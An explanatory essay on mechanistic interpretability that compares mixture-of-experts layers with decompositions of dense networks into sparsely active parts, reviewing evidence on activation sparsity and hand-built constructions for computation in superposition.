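# Neural networks as sparse mixtures of experts, and the competing ways of dividing them into parts

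## What it means to divide a network into experts

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the function does its task well, but leaves no record of which weights do what. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, therefore have to break the list into pieces small enough to analyse. One proposal treats the network as a large collection of small experts, only a few of which matter on any given input, but it is hard to say what the experts are.

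### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. The input enters as a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and each layer turns the vector it receives into a new one. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector for each token, and at the end gives a probability to every token that could come next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe these running vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back:

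new h = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h + Attention(h))

Here h is the content of the stream. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It has several heads, and each head scores how relevant the other positions are and brings over a weighted mix of what they hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One row of W₁ and the matching column of W₂ make up a neuron. The row determines what the neuron responds to, and the column determines what it adds to the stream. Many models replace ReLU with a smoother curve, so their neurons' activations are often close to zero but not exactly zero.

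### Layers with experts built in

Some networks have experts by design. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) described a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer with up to thousands of small networks, of which each input needs only a handful. The layer computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where x is the vector entering the layer, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i (usually a small MLP with its own weights), and gᵢ(x) is the share that expert i gets in the result. Most of the gᵢ are zero, and the computer skips those experts altogether.

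A router sets the shares. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) formally defines the common version, in which the router multiplies x by a matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the k highest scores, and converts them into positive shares that add up to one. If three experts score 2, 1 and −1 and k is 2, the shares are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

This separates a model's total parameters from its active ones, the weights used in a given forward pass. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 64 experts with two active, so each pass uses one thirty-second of the experts' weights. DeepSeek (2026) lists 552 billion parameters for V4.1-Flash, with 8 billion active on input and 16 billion on output, or roughly 1.4% and 2.9% of the total. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic the model does. In *Inference Economics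 of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) counts about two operations per parameter per token for a dense model, which uses all its weights every time. By that rule, 16 billion active parameters require about 32 billion operations per token, compared with more than a trillion for a dense model of 552 billion. The model still needs memory for all its experts, since the next token may use any of them.

The word "expert" probably overstates how specialised these parts are. The essay *Mixture of Experts* attributes the success of these models to the extra parameters they can hold for the same computation, and dismisses the picture of small specialised subnetworks as anthropomorphism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, are more willing to say that each expert specialises in the inputs it handles. Even if they are right, the designer chose the number and size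 of the experts before training, so a single expert may still contain many unrelated mechanisms.

### A dense network as a sum of parts

A dense network has no router and no internal walls. The factored view holds that it nevertheless behaves much as if it had them. Write θ for the full list of weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. The view then makes two claims. The weights are a sum of parts,

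θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

and for each input x there is a small set of parts, S(x), that gives nearly the same output as the whole:

f(x; the sum of the Pᵢ in S(x)) ≈ f(x; θ)

The parts and the rule that picks S(x) together make up a factorisation. Each part is a list as long as θ, though most of its entries may be zero. Parts can overlap. For example, a weight of 3 might be the sum of 5 from one part and −2 from another. The essay *making sense of parameter space decomposition* likens each part to a "little neural network" with its own weights.

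In The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, the host relays an analogy from Lee Sharkey, who works on these methods at the interpretability company Goodfire. Suppose someone had trained a giant mixture of experts and then merged all the experts into one ordinary network. Finding the parts would mean unmerging it. The analogy is loose, partly because no such merger took place. Running every expert in an MoE layer at once would also generally spoil its output, because training combined only a few of them at a time, whereas running every part of a factorisation gives back the original network. And a dense network has nothing built in that specifies S(x), so the method of Braun and colleagues has to run the whole network once before it can estimate which parts mattered.

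The two equations are also too easy to satisfy. Treating the entire network as a single part, active on every input, satisfies both. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring that each part be simple and that few parts be active on each input. These two requirements trade off against each other, even in a very small network.

Take a network with two inputs and four ReLU neurons. Every output weight is 1 and there are no bias terms, so the output is the sum of the four activations.

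| Neuron | Input weights | Activation on (1,0) | Activation on (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1,0) | 0 (ReLU stops −1) | 0 |
| 4 | (1,−1) | 1 | 0 (ReLU stops −1) |
| Output | | 2 | 1 |

With neurons as the parts, S(x) contains neurons 1 and 4 on the input (1,0), and only neuron 2 on (0,1). Neuron 3 is inactive on both inputs, but it is the only neuron that fires on (−1,0), where the output is 1.

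The zeros in the table have two causes, both of which Bushnaq and colleagues note in larger networks. On (1,0), neuron 2 outputs zero because its input weights are at right angles to the input, so their dot product is zero. Neuron 3 has a value of −1 on that input, which the ReLU sets to zero. One could also merge neurons 1 and 4 into a single part. One part would then be enough for either input, but it would be twice as large.

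### Removing parts and measuring the change

In the four-neuron network, S(x) can be read off a table, but in a real network researchers have to test a proposed S(x) by ablation. They multiply a part's weights by zero to remove it completely, or by a number between zero and one to remove it partly, and see whether the output changes. On the input (1,0), ablating neurons 2 and 3 leaves the output at 2, while ablating neuron 4 lowers it to 1. Halving neuron 3's input weights also leaves the output unchanged, because the ReLU maps both −1 and −0.5 to zero.

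It is harder to tell which parts are needed when some cancel each other out. If the example had two more neurons, with identical input weights but output weights of 1 and −1, removing both would never change the output, but removing only one would change it whenever they fire. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as needed on inputs where they fire, because they want the unneeded parts to be removable in any combination.

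A language model outputs a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token, so "nearly the same output" needs a measure. Cross-entropy loss uses only the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. It is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over a body of text, and lower is better. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71, the same loss as a model that always gave the right token a probability of about one in fifteen.

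The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two models with each other. If the original gives token t the probability p(t), and the ablated version gives it q(t), the divergence is

D(p, q) = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

The KL divergence is zero only when the original and ablated models assign the same probability to every token. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the ablated model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token is correct. Cross-entropy is 0.69 for both models, but the KL divergence is about 0.42. An ablation can thus change what a model predicts while leaving it just as good at prediction, which is a failure if the goal is to learn what this particular network computes.

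### Why a neuron may be the wrong part

Neurons were the natural parts in the four-neuron example partly because someone wrote the weights by hand. In trained language models, neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Under a fairly strict standard set by Barez and colleagues, a polysemantic neuron must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must alter the model's behaviour in connection with both. If such a neuron is active on some input, we can infer rather little from that about what the network is doing there.

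The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

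This arrangement causes interference between features. If the pentagon's arrows have length one, turning on a single feature gives a reading of 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU removes the neighbours' readings as well, but it also shrinks the true reading to 0.69. The arrangement works as long as features seldom occur together, because two at once can add up to a false signal. Spaces with many dimensions can fit far more features this way, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

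Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons might hold just two features, one along the direction (1,1) and the other along (1,−1). Both neurons would respond to both features because the features do not line up with the neurons, even though there are no more features than neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* distinguishes this case from superposition, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists the causes of polysemanticity as an open question.

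Under either explanation, neurons are a poor way to divide a network. A mechanism can also be bigger than a neuron. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue across several neurons in different layers. A neuron-by-neuron description of that network would be accurate but needlessly long, and the fact would not appear in it as one thing.

Parts that don't follow the boundaries between neurons are usually built from rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, u and v, so the entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Applied to an input x, it returns u multiplied by the number v·x, which measures how far x points along v. In the 67-million-parameter model, an MLP matrix has 768 × 3,072 entries, about 2.4 million, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers to specify.

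Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, but almost never in only one way. The 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, can be split into pieces that copy the first and second coordinates, or into pieces that copy the components along (1,1) and (1,−1). If every input lies on one of those two diagonals, each input needs both coordinate pieces but only one diagonal piece. The weights are the same under both divisions, so choosing between them depends on the inputs the network receives. Superposition widens the choice, because a matrix that handles more features than it has rows or columns may also need more pieces than it has rows or columns.

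Researchers have proposed three competing ways to divide a network into parts. The first uses units that the architecture already supplies, such as neurons and attention heads. The second uses directions in the activations, which a separate, sparser model learns to identify. The third uses vectors in weight space that sum to the original network's weights.

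## The case that only a small part matters on each input

The factored view needs a reason to expect that S(x), the set of parts needed on an input, will be small. The usual argument goes like this:

1. A trained network contains many mechanisms, and processing any one input takes only a few of them.
2. If a mechanism is idle on an input, one can ablate its weights there without changing the output.
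3. Different inputs leave different mechanisms idle, but the weights that make up a single mechanism tend to be needed on the same inputs.

It should therefore be possible to group weights that matter on the same inputs into parts, so that only a few parts matter on each input.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks don't use all their mechanisms at once, because a network that did would have no separable parts to find. That is a reason to hope the assumption is true rather than evidence for it, but the assumption is still plausible. For example, a model that has stored the colour of the sky has little use for that fact when completing a line of code. Most of the evidence, however, is about how many neurons one can remove on a given input before the output changes, which is easier to measure than how many mechanisms the network uses.

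### How a weight drops out

The four-neuron network showed both ways a weight can have no effect on the output for a given input. The weight may apply to a direction that is absent from the activations, or a later step, such as a ReLU, may remove its effect. When a ReLU returns zero, the weights on both sides of its neuron have no effect on the output. Changes to the incoming weights make no difference as long as the neuron's total input stays negative, and the outgoing weights are multiplied by zero. If the residual stream has 768 dimensions, this applies to 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights for each inactive neuron, or 1,536 in total.

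Removing a whole silent neuron doesn't change the network's output, but removing only part of it may, because the incoming weights may be what keeps it silent. Suppose they contribute −1 and the neuron's bias is 0.5, so the total is −0.5 and the neuron is off. Ablating the incoming weights alone leaves 0.5, which switches it on. The problem remains if the biases are kept together as one part that is active on every input, which is how Braun and colleagues treat them for simplicity.

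A piece's effect can be erased without a ReLU. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a piece can respond strongly at its own layer and still matter little to the output, because other pieces suppress its effect in later layers.

### Counting zeros

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted the non-zero activations in transformers that use ReLU. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, an average of 3.0% were non-zero at a time, or about 92 per layer. In ViT-B16, an image model, the figure was 6.3%. Before training, about half of T5's activations were non-zero, because a sum computed with random weights is as likely to be positive as negative. By the end of training, the share had fallen to between 1.1% and 12.0%, depending on the layer.

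The set of active neurons changes with the input, so the low average does not come from a few neurons accounting for all the activity while the rest are dead. Li and colleagues ran a trained T5 on about 410,000 token positions. In the first MLP layer, a few neurons fired about half the time, about 93.5% fired at fewer than one position in ten, and every neuron fired at least once. Larger models had a smaller percentage of active neurons, although widening a model still raised the absolute number.

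A neuron can also fire and contribute very little. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, looked for attention heads and neurons that could be skipped in OPT language models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters. They ran each input twice, first recording which heads and neurons produced large outputs, then using only those. Performance stayed about the same with up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the MLP neurons switched off, or roughly 85% of the parameters overall. Different inputs needed different subsets, so the unused units could not simply be deleted permanently.

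The first pass runs the entire network, so this experiment shows that a small sufficient set exists but not how to find it with little computation. Liu and colleagues then trained small predictors to estimate the set in advance, which more than doubled the speed of the largest model.

### Models that rarely produce a zero

Most current language models no longer use a plain ReLU. A common replacement is the SwiGLU layer:

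MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors, so each neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number. The SiLU function, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smoothed ReLU that maps −5 to about −0.03, where ReLU would give zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8% of activations were exactly zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU.

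The choice between ReLU and SiLU hardly affects how well a model works. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared them in models of the same size and found equivalent cross-entropy, with slightly better task accuracy for SiLU. Some recent models still produce exact zeros. Nemotron-H-8B squares the output of a ReLU, and *BitSparse* (2026) measured 92.7% zeros in that model's MLP layers, with almost no variation between batches of text.

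For the other models, one has to ask how many small activations could be set to zero without doing harm. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) kept the largest activations in each layer until they accounted for a chosen fraction of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. If the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the fraction is 0.8, only the first two are kept. The paper reports the largest share of neurons that could be removed this way while keeping 99% of the model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

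| Model | Removable neurons, pretrained | Removable neurons, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 44% | 45% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 69% |

These figures are well below the 95% in *Deja Vu*, but they probably understate what is possible, because Szatkowski and colleagues applied one simple rule to every layer. They could generally remove more from larger models, with exceptions such as the largest Qwen model. The share they could remove also varied considerably between tasks and depended on which values they removed. In the pretrained Gemma3-27B, they could remove 74% of the neurons' final activations, but only 53% of the gate values that go into them.

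*Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a test of prediction. It kept only the largest 30% of activations in SwiGLU layers, and perplexity rose by less than 3% in most models. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the loss rose by less than 0.03. As in *Deja Vu*, choosing the largest 30% required computing all the activations first.

The same pattern appears inside networks that already have experts. In *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) removed the neurons with the smallest gate values from the experts that the router had selected in three MoE models. Removing up to 60% of the neurons in those experts had a negligible effect on task performance, and large drops came only after 90%. In a layer that runs 8 of its 128 experts, removing 60% of the neurons in those 8 would leave 2.5% of the layer's neurons in use.

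They also rewrote each expert as a sum over its neurons:

E(x) = Σₖ Gₖ(x) Aₖx

Here Gₖ(x) is the gate value of neuron k, and Aₖ is a rank-one matrix made from the neuron's other weights. Written this way, every neuron is a tiny expert with its own gate. Cheng and colleagues trained models that use only half of the neurons in each selected expert, those with the largest gate values. These models matched ordinary MoE models with the same number of selected experts. Evidently, units smaller than the built-in experts can be switched off.

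### An exact mixture with too many experts

For ReLU networks, there is a way to make the comparison with a mixture of experts exact. Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, treat every path through the network as an expert, where a path picks one neuron from each hidden layer. They prove that the output is

y(x) = Σ_π f_π(x) g_π(x)

where π runs over all the paths. The gate f_π(x) is 1 if every neuron on the path is on, and 0 otherwise. The expert g_π(x) multiplies together the weights along the path and applies the result to the input, so it is just a linear function. The proof works because a ReLU either passes a number through unchanged or blocks it. Once we know which neurons are on, nothing nonlinear remains.

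A network with m neurons in each of h hidden layers has mʰ paths. For 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, that is about 7 × 10⁴¹. If 92 neurons fire in each layer, as in T5, around 4 × 10²³ paths are active. That is a tiny share of the total, but still far too many experts for anyone to read.

The paths are also poor candidates for parts. They share weights, so ablating a path by changing its weights disturbs a great many others. Their gates are complicated, because whether a neuron is on depends on all the ReLUs before it. Yadav and colleagues show that the inputs that activate a path can form several disconnected regions, and that a tiny change in the weights can alter those regions drastically. The theorem holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so it is not evidence that training has produced specialised experts.

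### How far the comparison with MoE holds

Goodfire likens one of its methods for dividing weights to learning "a super-granular Mixture-of-Experts distillation of the model". Conversely, an MoE model can be seen as a very coarse factorisation, since its experts together make up the layer's weights and only a few run on each input. The experts do badly on simplicity, but each still takes fewer numbers to describe than the whole layer.

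The experts in a mixture-of-experts model have a size fixed in advance, whereas the parts of a dense network could range from a lookup for a single fact to a large module. An expert also normally sits within one layer, but a part of a dense network may span several, as in the blue-sky example from Braun and colleagues.

A dense network has no router, so every part runs on every input. To establish whether a part's contribution was small enough to ignore, a researcher has to remove the part and decide how much change in the output to accept. An MoE model doesn't require this judgment for its unselected experts, because they do not run.

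### How much error to accept

*Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) set a strict standard and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from *Deja Vu*. The researchers represented each of 13 language models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, as a graph. The edges were the separate contributions to the residual stream: what each attention head brings from each earlier token, what each MLP layer adds as a whole, and what each position carries forward. They kept the edges with the largest contributions and compared the resulting probabilities with the original ones.

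Kervadec and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the earlier KL example, where three tokens' probabilities changed from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3, even though the most likely token stays the same. The error fell roughly in proportion to the share of edges kept. If a few edges accounted for most of the output, it should have fallen steeply once those edges were in place. With 30% of its edges, OLMo2-7B could typically recover the most likely next token, but not the full distribution. They conclude that these models generally compute densely.

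This is the strongest evidence against the claim that most of a language model is idle on each input, but it isn't conclusive. The method counts an MLP layer as one edge, so it cannot detect idle neurons inside the layer. Ranking edges by size could also discard small contributions that matter, which would make the computation look denser than it is. The results also give some support to the idea that the amount of computation needed varies with the input. Rarer words required more edges, longer contexts often required fewer, and inputs that required many edges in one model tended to require many in others.

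Benchmark accuracy can be too lenient a test of sparsity. Cheng and colleagues trained one model to use half of the neurons in each selected expert, chosen at random. It averaged 42.8% across ten tasks, compared with 45.0% for the ordinary MoE model and 45.7% for the one that chose neurons by their gates. Since choosing neurons at random lowered the average by only about two points from the ordinary model's, a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the remaining neurons carry out the original computation. Comparing the full output probabilities is much more informative, and it will usually make the network look less sparse.

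### Machinery that is always in use

Some parts of a network may be necessary on every input. Even an MoE model runs its attention layers and router on every token. In dense models, the biases may be needed every time. When Bushnaq and colleagues divided a language model's weights into parts, some of the parts were active on nearly all tokens.

This is a problem for the argument, because its method of finding parts relies on inputs that need one mechanism but not another. If every input needs both mechanisms, they will look like one part, even if they are quite different computations. The conclusion may therefore hold only for mechanisms that the network uses on some inputs but not others, leaving the rest as an undivided core.

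Sparsity in the MLP layers can also shift work to other parts of the network, which a count of idle MLP neurons would miss. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compared small transformers whose MLP layers were either ordinary or MoE. With the MLP layers removed, the MoE version kept 32.5% accuracy and the ordinary version 13.7%, which suggests that attention had taken over more of the task in the sparser model.

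### From idle neurons to idle mechanisms

Even if nearly all neurons were inactive on every input, many mechanisms could still be active, because neurons can be polysemantic and one active neuron may take part in two mechanisms. A single mechanism may also keep many neurons active. *Sparsity Moves Computation* found small transformers whose computation was spread over many neurons but concentrated in few directions. The number of active neurons therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of active mechanisms.

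Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that the silent neurons are merely a result of the training process, since the first steps of training tend to push activations down. When they trained the image model on pictures with random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer fired. Sparsity also emerged when they replaced the pictures with random pixels.

The experiment shows that low activation counts are weak evidence about what a network has learned, because we would probably see them whether the network used reusable mechanisms or a vast number of memorised cases. It doesn't show that sparse networks lack mechanisms, since a network that memorises random labels could still contain them, perhaps one for each picture.

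Counting something closer to mechanisms would be better. Bushnaq and colleagues did this by dividing the weight matrices of their 67-million-parameter model into rank-one pieces. Of the 9,972 pieces that were ever noticeably important, an average of 205, or 2.1%, were in use at each position in the text. This count is more relevant to the argument than any count of neurons, because the pieces can cut across neurons and attention heads. But it isn't neutral, because the method penalises every piece it marks as important and so actively searches for a sparse answer.

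Using only a small part of the model on each input also loses some of its ability. Keeping only the pieces with a predicted importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a 26% increase in perplexity. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training compute.

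## How one dense network can hold many small circuits

If a dense network is a sum of parts, those parts have to share neurons without disrupting one another's computations, and it isn't obvious that they can. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed how a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, but computing with features is harder than storing them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a one-layer MLP that uses superposition to compute the AND of every pair of its input features. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from logic gates to whole neural networks in *Circuits in Superposition*.

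They start with T small networks, or circuits, which have n parameters each and may do entirely unrelated things. One large network can run all of them, provided that no input calls on more than k at a time. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of parameters it needs is

N ≈ kTn

Capacity therefore grows with the number of weights rather than the number of neurons. Suppose the large network is 100 times as wide as each circuit. If every circuit had its own neurons, only 100 would fit. But the large network has 10,000 times as many weights as a circuit, so if only one circuit runs at a time, roughly 10,000 could fit.

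### Packing the circuits

Let each circuit have a residual stream of width d and m neurons per layer, and let the large network have a stream of width D and M neurons per layer. The construction has four steps:

1. Give each circuit d random directions in the large stream. The circuits together have more directions than the stream has dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly.
2. In each layer, assign every circuit neuron to about log M large neurons at random. Each large neuron ends up serving many circuits.
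3. Choose input weights that read a circuit's directions, apply the circuit's own weights, and send a copy of each result to all the large neurons on that circuit neuron's list.
4. After the ReLU, average the copies, apply the circuit's output weights, and write the result back along the circuit's directions.

This happens for all circuits at once, because each large weight matrix is a sum with one term per circuit. For the input weights, it is

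W_in = Σₜ Vₜ wₜ Eₜᵀ

where Eₜᵀ picks out circuit t's directions, wₜ holds the circuit's own input weights, and Vₜ makes the copies.

Two active circuits can interfere when they share a neuron in the large network, which then receives conflicting inputs and gives the wrong output. Each circuit neuron therefore needs several copies. When few circuits are active, most of the copies are right, so their average is nearly right.

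The other kind of interference comes from reading the stream. An inactive circuit should read zero, but its directions overlap slightly with those of the active circuits, so it picks up a little of their signal. Each large neuron carries the weights of many circuits, and their stray readings add up. Since these are as likely to be positive as negative, the total grows only with the square root of their number. Its typical size is proportional to

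√(kTmd log M / (MD))

Bushnaq and Mendel find that this noise is the main limit on how many circuits fit. The number of weights in a layer is proportional to the product of the two widths, so md/(MD) is about n/N. To keep the noise below a fixed level, N must then be at least proportional to kTn log M, which gives the parameter count.

### Stopping the noise from growing

The original error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, explain that an inactive circuit's activations are zero, but its weights still take in noise and pass it on. If nothing stops this, the error grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. When the circuits together have 100 times as many neurons as the large network, the error grows about tenfold per layer.

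The corrected version drops the residual stream and uses plain MLPs, with d neurons per layer in each circuit and D in the large network. It relies on the flat part of the ReLU, where a little noise doesn't change the output. If every circuit tolerates small errors while it is inactive, any neuron in the large network that serves only inactive circuits stays off. Noise can get through only at neurons that serve an active circuit. Each extra active circuit spills more signal into the others and lets noise through more neurons, so k, the number of active circuits, has to be small.

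Linsefors and Bushnaq also replaced the random assignment with one that gives each circuit neuron S large neurons and ensures that any two neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron. One active circuit can therefore shift an inactive circuit's reading by at most 1/S of its own signal. The assignment changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

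The typical errors, leaving out constant factors, are as follows.

| Layer | Inactive circuits | Active circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(kd/D) | √((k−1)d/D) |
| l, from 2 onward | √(kd/D) | √((l−1)kTd²/D²) |

Errors build up with depth only in active circuits. The largest error term also contains T, the total number of circuits, even though only k of them are active.

For the typical error to stay small, kTd² must be well below D², which is the kTn rule again. Ensuring that no circuit fails on any input takes more parameters. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that T can then be at most about D²/(k²d²), up to logarithmic factors, so the large network needs about k²Tn parameters.

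### A test with 557 rotations

The same researchers then tested the design in a real network whose weights they set by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, once per layer for five layers. A plain rotation passes on any noise it receives, so they added a switch to each circuit. The circuit rotates its vector when the switch is 1 and outputs zero when the switch is 0. At every layer, a step function turns switch values below 0.25 into 0 and values above 0.75 into 1. Each circuit needs four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two for the switch.

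One network with 1,000 neurons per layer held 557 of these circuits. Together the circuits have 2,228 neurons per layer, more than the network has, so they had to share neurons. Each circuit neuron had six copies in the network, and each of the network's neurons was part of about 13 circuits, so each circuit shared neurons with roughly 74 others.

Suppose one circuit is active, with its switch at 1. A neighbour that shares one of its six neurons reads an average of 1/6, or about 0.17, from its own switch. The step function removes this because it is below 0.25. If two circuits are active, about ten others will be neighbours of both, and most of those will read 2/6, or about 0.33. This is above 0.25, so the step function does not remove it, and circuits that should be idle begin to act. The real margin is smaller because this arithmetic ignores noise that builds up from other sources.

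The circuits did worse in the test than the formulas suggest. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing for the first four rotations, and all 557 did so for the first two. With two active, the first rotation was the only one on which all 557 did better than guessing. With three, at least one circuit did no better than guessing even on the first rotation.

For one active circuit, the researchers' refined error formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 after five rotations, but the measured error had reached about 1 by then, which is no better than guessing. The formula leaves out the possibility that noise switches on neurons that should be off. When that happens, the extra neurons let through more noise, which switches on still more neurons, a process the researchers call a "seizure".

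They found that the design works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. For circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. If the same threshold holds at a width of 10,000, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times what would fit without sharing. The theoretical advantage may therefore be real, but it appears only in fairly wide networks. Extra layers that remove noise might help, but they would make the network deeper.

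### The ping pong construction

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) avoids noise altogether by allowing only one circuit to be active. The layer consists of D/d blocks of d neurons each, plus some neurons for codes. Each circuit corresponds to an ordered pair of blocks, i and j. Its input starts in block i and comes with codes that identify both blocks.

The code for j sends a large negative input to every block in the next layer except j, so the ReLU sets the others to zero. Block j receives the contents of block i through weights that only this pair uses, so those weights can take any values. The next layer sends the result back from j to i in the same way, and so on until the circuit is finished. There are (D/d)² ordered pairs, so the network can hold that many circuits with no error.

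Gibson tested a version with 16,384 random circuits of width 8 in a layer of 1,280 neurons, or about 100 circuit neurons for each neuron in the layer. The rotation network had just over two. The test covered only one layer, but the output has the same format as the input, so further layers should work the same way.

A commenter on the post objected that the input encoding step could itself carry a description of the circuit's weights, so the network would need only a general-purpose emulator to run the circuit. Gibson accepted this as a fairly strong argument against counting circuits this way. Any parameter count has to include the parameters that prepare the input.

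The construction also shows how a factorisation can go wrong. If each block is one neuron and each layer has eight blocks, a circuit between two layers is a single weight joining one of eight neurons to one of eight in the next layer, which makes 64 circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a version of this that fits in layers of width 21.

A matrix with a single non-zero entry has rank one, so each circuit is a rank-one piece. But the eight circuits that start at the same neuron fill one column, and a matrix with only one non-zero column also has rank one. The same weights can therefore be written as a sum of either 64 rank-one pieces or eight, and each input needs exactly one piece either way. A method that looks for rank-one pieces and counts how many are active scores the two divisions equally, although each of the eight merged pieces contains eight unrelated computations. Bushnaq and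 colleagues added a penalty on frequently active pieces to break such ties.

### What the packings imply for the parts

In Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, the large network's weights are exactly a sum of vectors, one per circuit, and only k of the circuits do useful work on any input. A dense network has this structure under the factored view. The construction also shows that a network's weights can divide cleanly into circuits even when its activations are in superposition.

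A layer can store exponentially many features, but it can compute with far fewer, because each independent computation takes some minimum number of bits to specify and those bits have to fit in the weights. Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that a network can't implement more distinct operations than it has parameters. Linsefors and Bushnaq's formulas, without their constants, imply that a layer of width 1,000 with one active item of width 4 can store about 9 trillion items but compute with only about 62,500. The search for mechanisms is therefore much smaller than the storage figure suggests.

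Each circuit uses many neurons, and each of those neurons serves many circuits, so the parts need not match individual neurons. They need not match layers either, because if the large network is deeper than a circuit, copies of one circuit neuron can be in several layers. The stream at any one layer may then contain half-finished results that make little sense on their own. A circuit's internal variables don't have to be single directions, because the construction doesn't restrict how a circuit represents things within its own space.

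Linsefors and Bushnaq expect each circuit to use only a small share of the neurons, since any connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. Many neurons can still be active at once, because active neurons can block noise as well as inactive ones can. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is constant for every x above 1, where both neurons are on. The two also note that about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at a time, far more than their own design would produce.

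### Whether training produces such packings

People chose the weights in all these constructions, so the constructions show what a network can hold, but not what it learns in training. Bushnaq and Mendel think real networks probably don't work in exactly this way, and they don't know whether real data is sparse enough for rarely active circuits to be an advantage.

Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs and ignored the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the gain to a flaw in the task, which mixed some inputs into the target outputs of others. The gain disappeared when they removed the mixing.

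In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) left out the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which penalises large errors more heavily. With the squared error, the network learned half the inputs perfectly and ignored the others, but with the fourth power it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs, much like the copies in the hand-built designs. However, this tests only the easier half of the problem, because the network has one layer of neurons and, in Linsefors and Bushnaq's analysis, the largest errors start at the second.

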